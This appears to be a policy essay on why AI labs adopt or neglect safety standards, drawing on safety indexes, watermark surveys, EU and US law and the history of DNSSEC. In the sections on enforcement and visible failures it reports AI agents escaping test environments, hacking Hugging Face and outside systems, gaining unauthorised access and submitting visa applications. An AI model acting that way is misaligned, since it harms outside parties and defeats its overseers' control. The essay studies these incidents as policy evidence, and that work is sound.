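The AI Safety Index found that almost no company had its safety tests independently reviewed. Anthropic's framework commits it to outside audits, but one of the Index's experts still wrote that the company had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Outsiders do test some models before release, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their testers, which may make the testers less independent. OpenAI also said that outsiders had finished testing only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. Testing that finishes this late can still protect the public,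 but it can't prevent harm that the model has already caused inside the lab.

Employees can reveal what documents leave out, if they are not afraid to speak. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. The experts judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not lived up to their policies, and they criticized Meta most, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

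Checks are rarer still for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing or programming with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for eight kinds of safety information in public documents on 30 widely used agents, up to the end of 2025, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. It found documented outside testing for only three agents: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming agent Codex. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four responded with substantive comments.

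Most of these agents run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A lab's tests of that model do not show what happens when another company connects it to a customer's email and payment details. Only four of the agents had a published safety report on the agent itself. Companies that sell tools for building agents often leave the safeguards to their customers, who may know much less about the model. An audit of the labs alone would miss this part of the market.

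### Chinese and open-weight developers

Some developers, including those of many of the most capable Chinese models, release their model weights for anyone to download. They cannot withdraw a model later, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so testing before release matters more than it does for a model that stays on the lab's own servers.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral all release open-weight models, and none of them had a safety framework in the index. Chinese law or culture cannot fully explain this, because Mistral is French. Meta had also released open-weight models but did publish a framework, so releasing open weights does not prevent a lab from publishing one.

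When Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Z.ai about its plans for keeping human-level AI under control, the company replied that its models had not reached that level and that it preferred not to release the plans. The models' current level is a weak reason for withholding the plans, because a plan is most useful before the danger arrives. The institute's 2026 experts described Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers, but criticised Chinese labs for leaving safety strategy to the government. Chinese rules require providers to report unlawful content to the authorities, so some safety work may reach officials without being published.

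Staufer and colleagues found a safety framework for one of five Chinese agents, Z.ai's, and two native speakers checked for documents that existed only in Chinese. METR and Future of Life Institute both report that Z.ai has no framework. They probably disagree because Staufer and colleagues also counted broader policies on responsible AI, so a count of frameworks is hard to interpret without a definition.

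*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured disclosure more broadly, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators that cover training data, computing power, safety tests and the effects of a model after its release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Releasing a model's weights did not guarantee a high score. Among open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

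The average score for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had replaced many of the indicators, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. They had also added new companies, but these cannot explain all of the fall, because Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Some disclosures also disappeared. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

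Seven companies prepared their own reports for the index, and they scored considerably higher than the six whose information the researchers had to collect. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Publishing an index may therefore do more to embarrass the lowest-ranked companies than to improve the others.

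### A mark that a machine can check

Outsiders can check for themselves whether AI-generated images are marked, rather than rely on a lab's word. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) did this for 50 popular image generators.

The simplest mark is a line of text in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the pixels. Anyone can edit or delete it. C2PA, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, adds a signature that exposes changes:

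1. The image generator writes a statement of the image's origin, such as the name of the tool.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short string that changes if the image does, and adds this to the statement.
3. It signs the statement with a private key and stores everything in the metadata.
4. A verification tool checks the signature and the hash, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

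DNSSEC has one root key, whereas C2PA relies on a trust list. Whoever maintains a tool's list decides whose signatures the tool accepts. The C2PA coalition offers its own public tool, and large AI companies have strong influence in the coalition. Six of the eight White House signatories that made sound or image models sat on its steering committee. This probably helps adoption among those companies, but it also lets them shape a standard meant to hold them to account.

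Social media platforms often strip image metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy, which removes even a valid signature before anyone sees the image. Viewers then can't tell that the image was ever signed, because images have no equivalent of DNSSEC's DS record.

An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it consists of tiny changes to the pixels. Google has published a tool that detects its watermark, but outsiders cannot check images for Meta's because Meta has not released the model needed to detect it. A watermark or hash can also help recover a C2PA statement that a platform has removed, if someone has kept a copy.

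Rijsbosch and colleagues generated at least two images with each of 50 systems. One prompt was harmless ("A PhD student"), and the other usually asked for a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the metadata, ran the available watermark detectors and read each company's documentation. They found machine-readable marks in 19 systems (38%), though in five of those the mark was missing from some images. They would have missed any watermark that a company had not disclosed, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

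| Where the system's model came from | Systems tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own model | 10 | 8 |
| Another company's model, used over a connection to it | 15 | 6 |
| An open model on the hosting site Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| A model that the company did not name | 15 | 3 |

Marks were common where one company controlled both the model and the product, and rare elsewhere. OpenAI and Stability AI marked images in their own products, but the marks did not automatically carry over to other companies' apps. Rijsbosch and colleagues often could not find Stability AI's watermark in systems built on its models. DNSSEC's DS records get lost in much the same way, when one company has to pass them to another.

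Only five systems used C2PA: ChatGPT, Adobe's Firefly, Runway, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Mistral's Le Chat. Mistral used it despite having no safety framework and coming last in the AI Safety Index. A lab that ignores one voluntary standard may still adopt another, especially one that requires little more than a software change.

Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems added one to the fake photograph, but five of them let users remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. The other four, or 8% of all the systems tested, kept the label on. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid permanent labels, since many customers want images that do not look artificial.

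The researchers ran their tests before the EU's legal duty to mark AI output was due to apply, so the results show what companies did voluntarily. In Staufer and colleagues' later survey of 30 agents, only three supported watermarks on the media they generated, which suggests that marking had not become routine by the end of 2025. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the survey that signed its requests to websites, which lets a site verify where they come from. Six others sent the same identification as an ordinary Chrome browser, which makes them hard to distinguish from human visitors.

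### The retreat from promises to pause

The most demanding promise in a safety framework is to stop development if the lab cannot make a model safe. Anthropic published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with version 3.0, which no longer commits it to pause on its own. Anthropic now says only that it will consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version turns binding commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

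The case for such a condition is that a lab that stops alone may lose customers and influence to less careful rivals without making anyone much safer. But the condition also lets each lab cite the others as a reason not to stop. One of the institute's experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute called on the company to reverse it. The institute also pointed out that Anthropic's warnings had become sharper as its commitments became weaker. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%.

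The experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated, as Anthropic had. By their account, OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier commitments to pause. In December 2025, METR had credited eight companies, including these four, with conditions for halting development. Someone using a checklist can easily miss a change like this, because a policy that commits a company only to considering a pause still mentions one.

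APNIC's daily test reveals when an internet provider turns DNSSEC validation off. But outsiders can tell that a lab has weakened its safety framework only by comparing the old text with the new, and Stelling and colleagues complain that labs seldom publish a list of changes with reasons. The texts also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy after 3.0, while Stelling and colleagues based the company's 34% score on version 2.2, from May 2025.

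Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support it. But they would do this only if several leading companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. They did not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended, and none of them offered to go first. Ozment and Schechter's model likewise predicts that nobody will go first in adopting a security protocol that benefits nobody until others adopt it.

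## What changes when AI standards carry legal or commercial consequences

A lab that refuses to adopt a safety standard first may still adopt it if there are consequences for not doing so. A discount of €0.28 a year per signed domain was enough to get large Dutch registrars to adopt DNSSEC. AI labs have faced comparable consequences only since August 2025, when the European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models. A California law followed in January 2026. Both laws build on practices that some labs had already adopted voluntarily, such as safety frameworks.

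### What the EU's code asks of a lab

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how a company can do this, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Companies may choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way.

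The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third covers only models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text. A signatory with a new model of this kind has to do the following:

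1. It writes a safety framework that defines tiers of risk and the safeguards each tier would require. The framework also estimates when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The company must approve it at least two weeks before release.
2. During development it runs quick tests at points fixed in advance, for example after a certain amount of training.
3. Before release it carries out a full assessment and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
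4. By the day of release it normally gives the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, a report that justifies the decision. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test.
5. After release it keeps the report up to date and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

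Some of these duties address faults that auditors found in the voluntary frameworks. A signatory has to list and explain every change to its framework, which labs seldom did before. It also has to justify any decision not to use an independent outside tester. But each company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it can choose a lax threshold if the AI Office accepts its reasoning.

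The public learns much less than the AI Office does. Signatories need only publish summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. An auditor who relies on public documents could therefore miss a real improvement.

### What a signature is worth

A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will then focus on whether the company follows the code. A company that refuses must show compliance another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information and access to its models. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office promised to assume good faith if their early implementation had gaps.

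Signing the code may also reduce a company's fine, because under the European Commission's *Article 101* the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused to sign, so "forcing" is too strong. Still, a signature doesn't show that a company is enthusiastic about the code, because signing also saves it paperwork.

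### Who signed, and who did not

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission gives no reason for the lower number. Many of the 21 are small or specialised companies that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the total matters less than the few large companies among them.

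xAI signed only the safety chapter. It accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed, and must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta rejected the whole code, arguing that it restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. No Chinese developer has signed.

Seven of the nine labs in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had signed the Seoul commitments, which carried no penalty, but only five signed the code's safety chapter. Meta and Z.ai signed only the Seoul commitments. Companies may be less willing to sign a promise if a regulator will check it, which is a reason not to judge a standard by its number of signatories. Z.ai may also have less business in Europe to protect.

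Mistral signed the code in full, yet the index found no safety framework from it in June 2026. Mistral may have had no model that counted as a systemic risk, in which case the code did not require a framework. Or it may have given one to the AI Office without publishing it, as the code can allow. Outsiders cannot tell whether one of these explanations is right or Mistral broke its commitment.

### Enforcement since August 2026

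The EU AI Act's duties applied to new general-purpose models for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, though losing access to the European market might cost it more.

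The European Commission says it prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" and would turn to its new powers if dialogue fails. Its staff is also limited. Shortly before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The drafters of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit and 200 overall.

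The first reported use came within weeks. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission asked selected developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. It left out some others because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

Two incidents that summer presented a harder case. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked the hosting site Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing a Euronews report). The Commission can fine a company that gives it an incomplete or misleading answer, whereas a company can ignore a researcher's questionnaire with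 little consequence.

Both labs replied. In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January. Nobody has yet paid a fine under these rules.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption includes internal testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The code applies to a model's whole life, including development before release. If the lawyers are right, the code's commitments on internal testing may be entirely voluntary, even for a lab that has signed it.

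### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the statutory text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*. The law also requires reports on new models and critical safety incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns.

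Companies may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) lists false statements about risk and failure to follow the company's own framework among the violations. The law thus makes companies' published promises legally binding. Before that, xAI had risked only criticism when it released Grok 4 without the usual test report.

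The bill's sponsors weakened it to win support. Amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Without audits, the attorney general will depend heavily on incident reports and employees to learn of a breach. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that members of the public cannot sue, except for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation.

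Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) compared SB 53 with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was then a pending bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

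| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the strictest duties | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Large developers, on terms close to California's |
| Safety documents for the public | Summaries, where necessary (under the code) | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Safety framework |
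| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

A Californian penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. Such penalties can embarrass a large lab or add up over many violations, but a single one is unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing a model early.

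Congress may replace both state laws. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In December, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though a federal standard had become possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). A lab that expects an override has less reason to spend money on complying with state laws.

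### Customers, insurers and government buyers

Browser makers spread HTTPS by penalising sites that lacked it. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent is a customer who insists on a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. An auditor who certifies a company confirms that it has procedures for assessing risks, assigning responsibility and correcting faults. The certificate does not show that any particular model is safe, or that the company would hold back an unsafe one.

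Some customers ask for certification. Microsoft, for example, has required it of some suppliers whose AI systems have sensitive uses. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, months before duties under the EU's AI Act began and almost a year before California's, so neither law required it. Customer demand may have been the reason, but the AI Act had already passed, and the company could have been preparing for it.

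The cause of later certifications is even harder to identify. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use international standards, and the EU code lets signatories rely on such standards where the two overlap. A rise in certifications would therefore not show that customers had demanded them. Better evidence would be contracts that require certification, or a difference in certification rates between companies that sell mainly to businesses and those that sell mainly to consumers.

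Insurers could in principle charge less to cover a well-tested AI system, much as they do for a building with sprinklers. But in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them simply exclude claims arising from generative AI. An insurer that uses these clauses has no reason to find out which AI companies are careful.

Government procurement can even discourage labs from restricting how their models are used. In early 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Those limits are separate from the tests in a safety framework, but the dispute showed other labs that a powerful buyer may punish a company for setting limits.

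### Before and after each duty

A fair test of the laws would compare what labs did before and after each duty began. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for the EU. In July 2025, it compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with what leading companies had already committed to or done voluntarily. Repeating the comparison now would show which gaps had closed, but not why they had closed.

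The evidence from individual labs is mixed. xAI published the final version of its safety framework in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began and a few weeks after it agreed to sign the safety chapter. The law may have sped up publication, but xAI had already promised a framework in Seoul, and the final version was less specific than the draft.

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 made companies' own frameworks enforceable, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. Such a law can discourage ambitious promises, because a lab can be penalized for breaking them. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits Anthropic's own, which referred to competitors, and SB 53 does not require anyone to promise a pause. Either way, the law did not prevent the change. Laws that require a framework are more likely to ensure that one exists than to preserve its strictest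 commitments.

Marks on AI output should eventually allow a better test of the effect of a legal duty, because outsiders can check them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks in 38% of the 50 image generators they scanned before any such duty applied. The EU's duty began on 2 August 2026, by which time more than 180 organisations had signed a separate code on marking, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A second scan of the same generators would show how many now mark their images, which the number of signatories does not.

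The Dutch security.txt reward is much stronger evidence than anything available for AI labs because it was a single change that applied to millions of domains. The AI laws apply to perhaps a dozen companies, most of which face several of the laws at once. The EU's duties, California's law and the EU's enforcement powers all arrived within twelve months, while the models were changing fast. Labs also knew the dates long in advance and could adapt early, which would make each law's effect look smaller than it was.

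California's revenue threshold may offer a way around this. A company takes on extra duties when its revenue passes $500 million, so the timing depends on its sales rather than the legislature's calendar. If several companies published or tightened a framework soon after crossing that line, while similar companies just below it did not, the law would be the most likely reason. But only a few developers train models large enough for the law to cover, so this comparison may never include more than two or three companies.

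## Which causes recur among AI labs, and where labs differ from registrars

The AI laws are too recent, and cover too few companies, to show why a lab adopts or ignores a safety standard. DNSSEC has a much longer record, and the evidence on its low uptake suggests seven causes: most of the benefit goes to others, customers do not ask for it, it is complicated, its failures are public, many parties have to act, cheaper protection was available, and governments and companies disputed who should hold the root key. Most of these causes recur among AI labs, though often for only some standards. Labs also face a pressure that registrars hardly faced, because a lab that takes time over safety may fall behind a rival.

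### Benefits that go to others

A domain owner who adopts DNSSEC does the work and risks an outage, while much of the protection goes to visitors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a similar mismatch in AI and compares it to a car with faulty brakes. The buyer can refuse to pay for such a car, but the pedestrians it endangers have no part in the sale. Many victims of a serious AI accident may likewise never have been customers of the company responsible.

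A company also cannot lose more than it can pay. If a lab worth $500 billion could remove a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the world $5 trillion, doing so would be worth $50 billion to the world but at most $5 billion to the lab's owners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a mismatch even among labs. In its model of a three-lab race, a catastrophe at one lab would ruin all three, so each lab takes account of only a third of the danger it adds by going faster.

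Companies' behaviour is consistent with the theory. Rijsbosch and colleagues had image generators make a fake photograph, and more than half of the generators that visibly labelled it let the customer remove the label. The label protects people who see the image, but the customer pays. This cause recurs strongly among AI labs, at least for standards meant to protect the public.

### Customers who do not ask

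Registrars said that customers did not ask for DNSSEC, and many domain owners had never heard of it. Customers of AI labs may well have heard of AI's dangers, but Askell and colleagues doubt that they can judge which system is safer. Most people cannot assess the software that flies a plane, and a complex AI model is no easier to assess. Customers who cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one will not pay more for the safe one. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor way to find out if a failure might be catastrophic.

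Demand is stronger for safety that customers can see. A lab whose programming agent deletes files will lose business, whatever the law requires. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability and the value of reliable systems can change the outcome. Some business customers, such as Microsoft, already require certificates from certain suppliers.

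Weak demand therefore recurs among AI labs mainly for protection against rare disasters, the main concern of safety frameworks. This argument is largely theoretical. A good test, modeled on the purchases from registrars, would offer business customers two similar models, one of them independently audited, and measure how much more they would pay for the audited one.

### Complexity

In the German survey of companies and other organisations, lack of expertise was the most common reason for not using DNSSEC. The large AI labs have plenty of skilled staff, but nobody has yet worked out a reliable procedure for them to follow.

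The changes to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, illustrate this. In April 2026 and again in July, Anthropic revised how it defines the threshold for models that could automate AI research. The second time, it decided that a case where progress stayed steady but would have been much slower without AI's help would not count. Anthropic noted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May.

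A domain owner without expertise can move to a company that signs by default, but a lab has no equivalent way to buy a finished test for dangerous behaviour. Askell and colleagues add that a company may be overconfident about a system it does not fully understand, and so fail to see that it needs more testing. Complexity strongly hinders the adoption of tests and thresholds, but hardly affects the marking of AI output, which Mistral adopted without having a safety framework.

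### Failures that everyone can see

DNSSEC outages are public, but the attacks it prevents usually leave no record, and labs face the same imbalance. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that the US government's AI task force took its first action in October 2026, after an Anthropic model in testing submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A lab that looks hard for dangerous behaviour will probably find more of it than a careless rival, and so have more to report.

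However, a faulty DNSSEC signature causes an outage that the domain would not otherwise have had, whereas an AI safety test usually reveals a danger that already exists. Some tests do cause harm, such as the one in which an OpenAI agent escaped and hacked Hugging Face.

Ignoring a danger can also become a public embarrassment. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Fear of visible failure therefore pushes labs both toward and away from safety practices. It probably discourages disclosure more than testing, but a few incidents are weak evidence for either effect.

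### Many hands and cheaper substitutes

A lab can write and follow a safety framework without anyone's help, whereas a DS record may have to pass through four hand-overs. Dependence on several parties becomes a problem again when one company builds on another's model. For example, marks on AI images are often lost at that point. This dependence is a strong cause of partial uptake for marks and AI agents, but is nearly absent for frameworks.

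DNSSEC also lost much of its appeal because easier protections became available, first the 2008 patch and then HTTPS. For a lab, the easier alternative to slowing development is to spend more on safety while continuing at the same speed. In Gan's model, three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research, five times the baseline, the chance would fall to about 54%. If all three kept to the same slower pace, it would fall to about 4%. These numbers depend on assumptions nobody can check, but they illustrate how a substitute can be worth having and still leave most of the danger.

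Other substitutes may protect a lab's reputation more than the public. On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge that calls for four layers of controls and audits. Donald Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu, but it has no penalties, and signing it is much easier than passing a strict audit. HTTPS stops many forgeries, whereas a pledge reduces danger only if the labs act on it. It is hard to show that any lab signed the accord to avoid something stricter.

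### Who should judge the labs

The closest counterpart to DNSSEC's root key is the authority to test AI models and decide whether they are safe enough. Labs, governments and researchers disagree about who should have it.

The accord lets the labs judge themselves first. Basu reports that Trump praised its "tremendous self-policing" and that David Sacks, his AI adviser, treated the matter as settled, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but called it only "a start". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed on dates with the task force in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it aims to have an independent board committee review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to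 finish.

Auditors may hesitate to criticise a lab that chooses and pays them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai has an interest in the answer as head of a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors deep access to non-public information so they can test a lab's systems and practices against standards and verify its claims about them.

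According to Anthropic's policy, the best long-run arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. These could be national regulators, with private auditors and standards bodies as a first step. Anthropic plans to let outside reviewers assess its own risk reports and publish their criticisms. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers.

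Governments differ in how much power they have claimed over AI models. The European Commission can evaluate a model and order its withdrawal. A US order of June 2026 lets labs give security agencies early access to the AI systems most capable of hacking, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gets no power to approve or block a release.

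An international body is the most ambitious option. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement under which verification authorities would place full-time auditors inside high-risk organisations. To protect trade secrets, AI systems would also screen the organisations' code and pass on only what was relevant to compliance. Inspectors would still have to confirm that all relevant code was screened and that nobody had fooled the AI reviewer. Such an agreement would need China's participation, and Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

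The dispute over who should assess AI models resembles the one over who should hold DNSSEC's root key. In both, countries distrust one another and nobody wants a rival to hold a veto. But DNSSEC needed a single root key, so engineers could not sign the root until someone had settled who would hold it. Several organizations can assess the same AI model, and labs have published safety frameworks without waiting for agreement on who the assessors should be.

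AI auditors also have a harder task than the people who use the DNSSEC root key. Those people follow a script, and anyone can check the resulting signature, but an auditor has to exercise judgment. Requiring three officers out of seven protects the root key against one or two dishonest people, but the auditors on a panel could all be honest and still make the same mistake.

Custody matters most for a joint pause. Leading labs have said they would stop only if their rivals also stopped, under terms everyone could verify. They can't meet that condition without a verifier they all accept. Disagreement over custody has therefore done little to hold back safety frameworks, but it could block a pause, much as it once delayed the signing of the DNS root.

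| Cause of DNSSEC's low uptake | Does it recur among labs? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits go to others | Strongly | Theory, and labels that customers can remove |
| Customers do not ask | Mainly for rare disasters | Mostly theory |
| Complexity | Strongly for tests and thresholds, hardly for marks | Repeated changes to Anthropic's thresholds |
| Visible failures | Partly, though silence is risky too | A few incidents |
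| Many hands | For marks and agents, but not for a lab's own framework | Surveys of image generators and agents |
| Cheaper substitutes | Partly | Gan's model and the terms of the accord |
| Disputed custody | Little for frameworks, perhaps decisively for a joint pause | The labs' stated conditions |

### Where labs and registrars differ

AI safety standards depend on far fewer companies than DNSSEC does. The drafters of the EU's safety chapter expected it to cover 5 to 15 developers, while DNSSEC depends on the owners of some 380 million domains and on everyone who sells or runs them. The difference is smaller in practice, because 31 companies ran the servers for just over half of all .com, .net and .org domains in the 2017 study. They could have brought DNSSEC to most of the domains by changing their defaults, but few did, so having few decision-makers does not by itself make agreement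 likely.

A lab controls its product from training to release, so it has less excuse for delay than a registrar, which depends on resellers and registries. A missing DS record could be the fault of a reseller or a registry, but a lab that never tested its model is solely responsible for that failure.

Compliance is much harder to check for AI safety standards than for DNSSEC. SIDN could automatically test every signed .nl domain each day and pay only for the correctly signed ones. Most AI safety claims can't be verified automatically, so a lab that doubts its rivals' claims has no quick way to check them.

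The content of AI standards is also unsettled, and waiting can be sensible when a standard is likely to change. Anthropic published five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, while the core of DNSSEC has stayed the same since 2005. DNSSEC was also unsettled before then, and an owner who had built a system around either of its first two specifications would have had to change it in 2005.

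The largest difference is that AI labs race to release models. A lab that spends an extra month on safety tests may release its model after a competitor's, while a registrar that spends a month on DNSSEC loses little to a competitor that does not.

### How a race can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

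The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing, which the model represents by e, for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and that none knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level S, and each wins with probability 1/n. One team now considers lowering its safety level by a small amount ε:

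1. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ.
2. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth S × e to the team. Its expected gain is therefore εSe/μ.
3. If it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.
4. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, so Se/μ = 1/n. This gives S = μ/(en), or full safety if the result is above 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − S. For μ = 1 it works out as follows:

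| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| e = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

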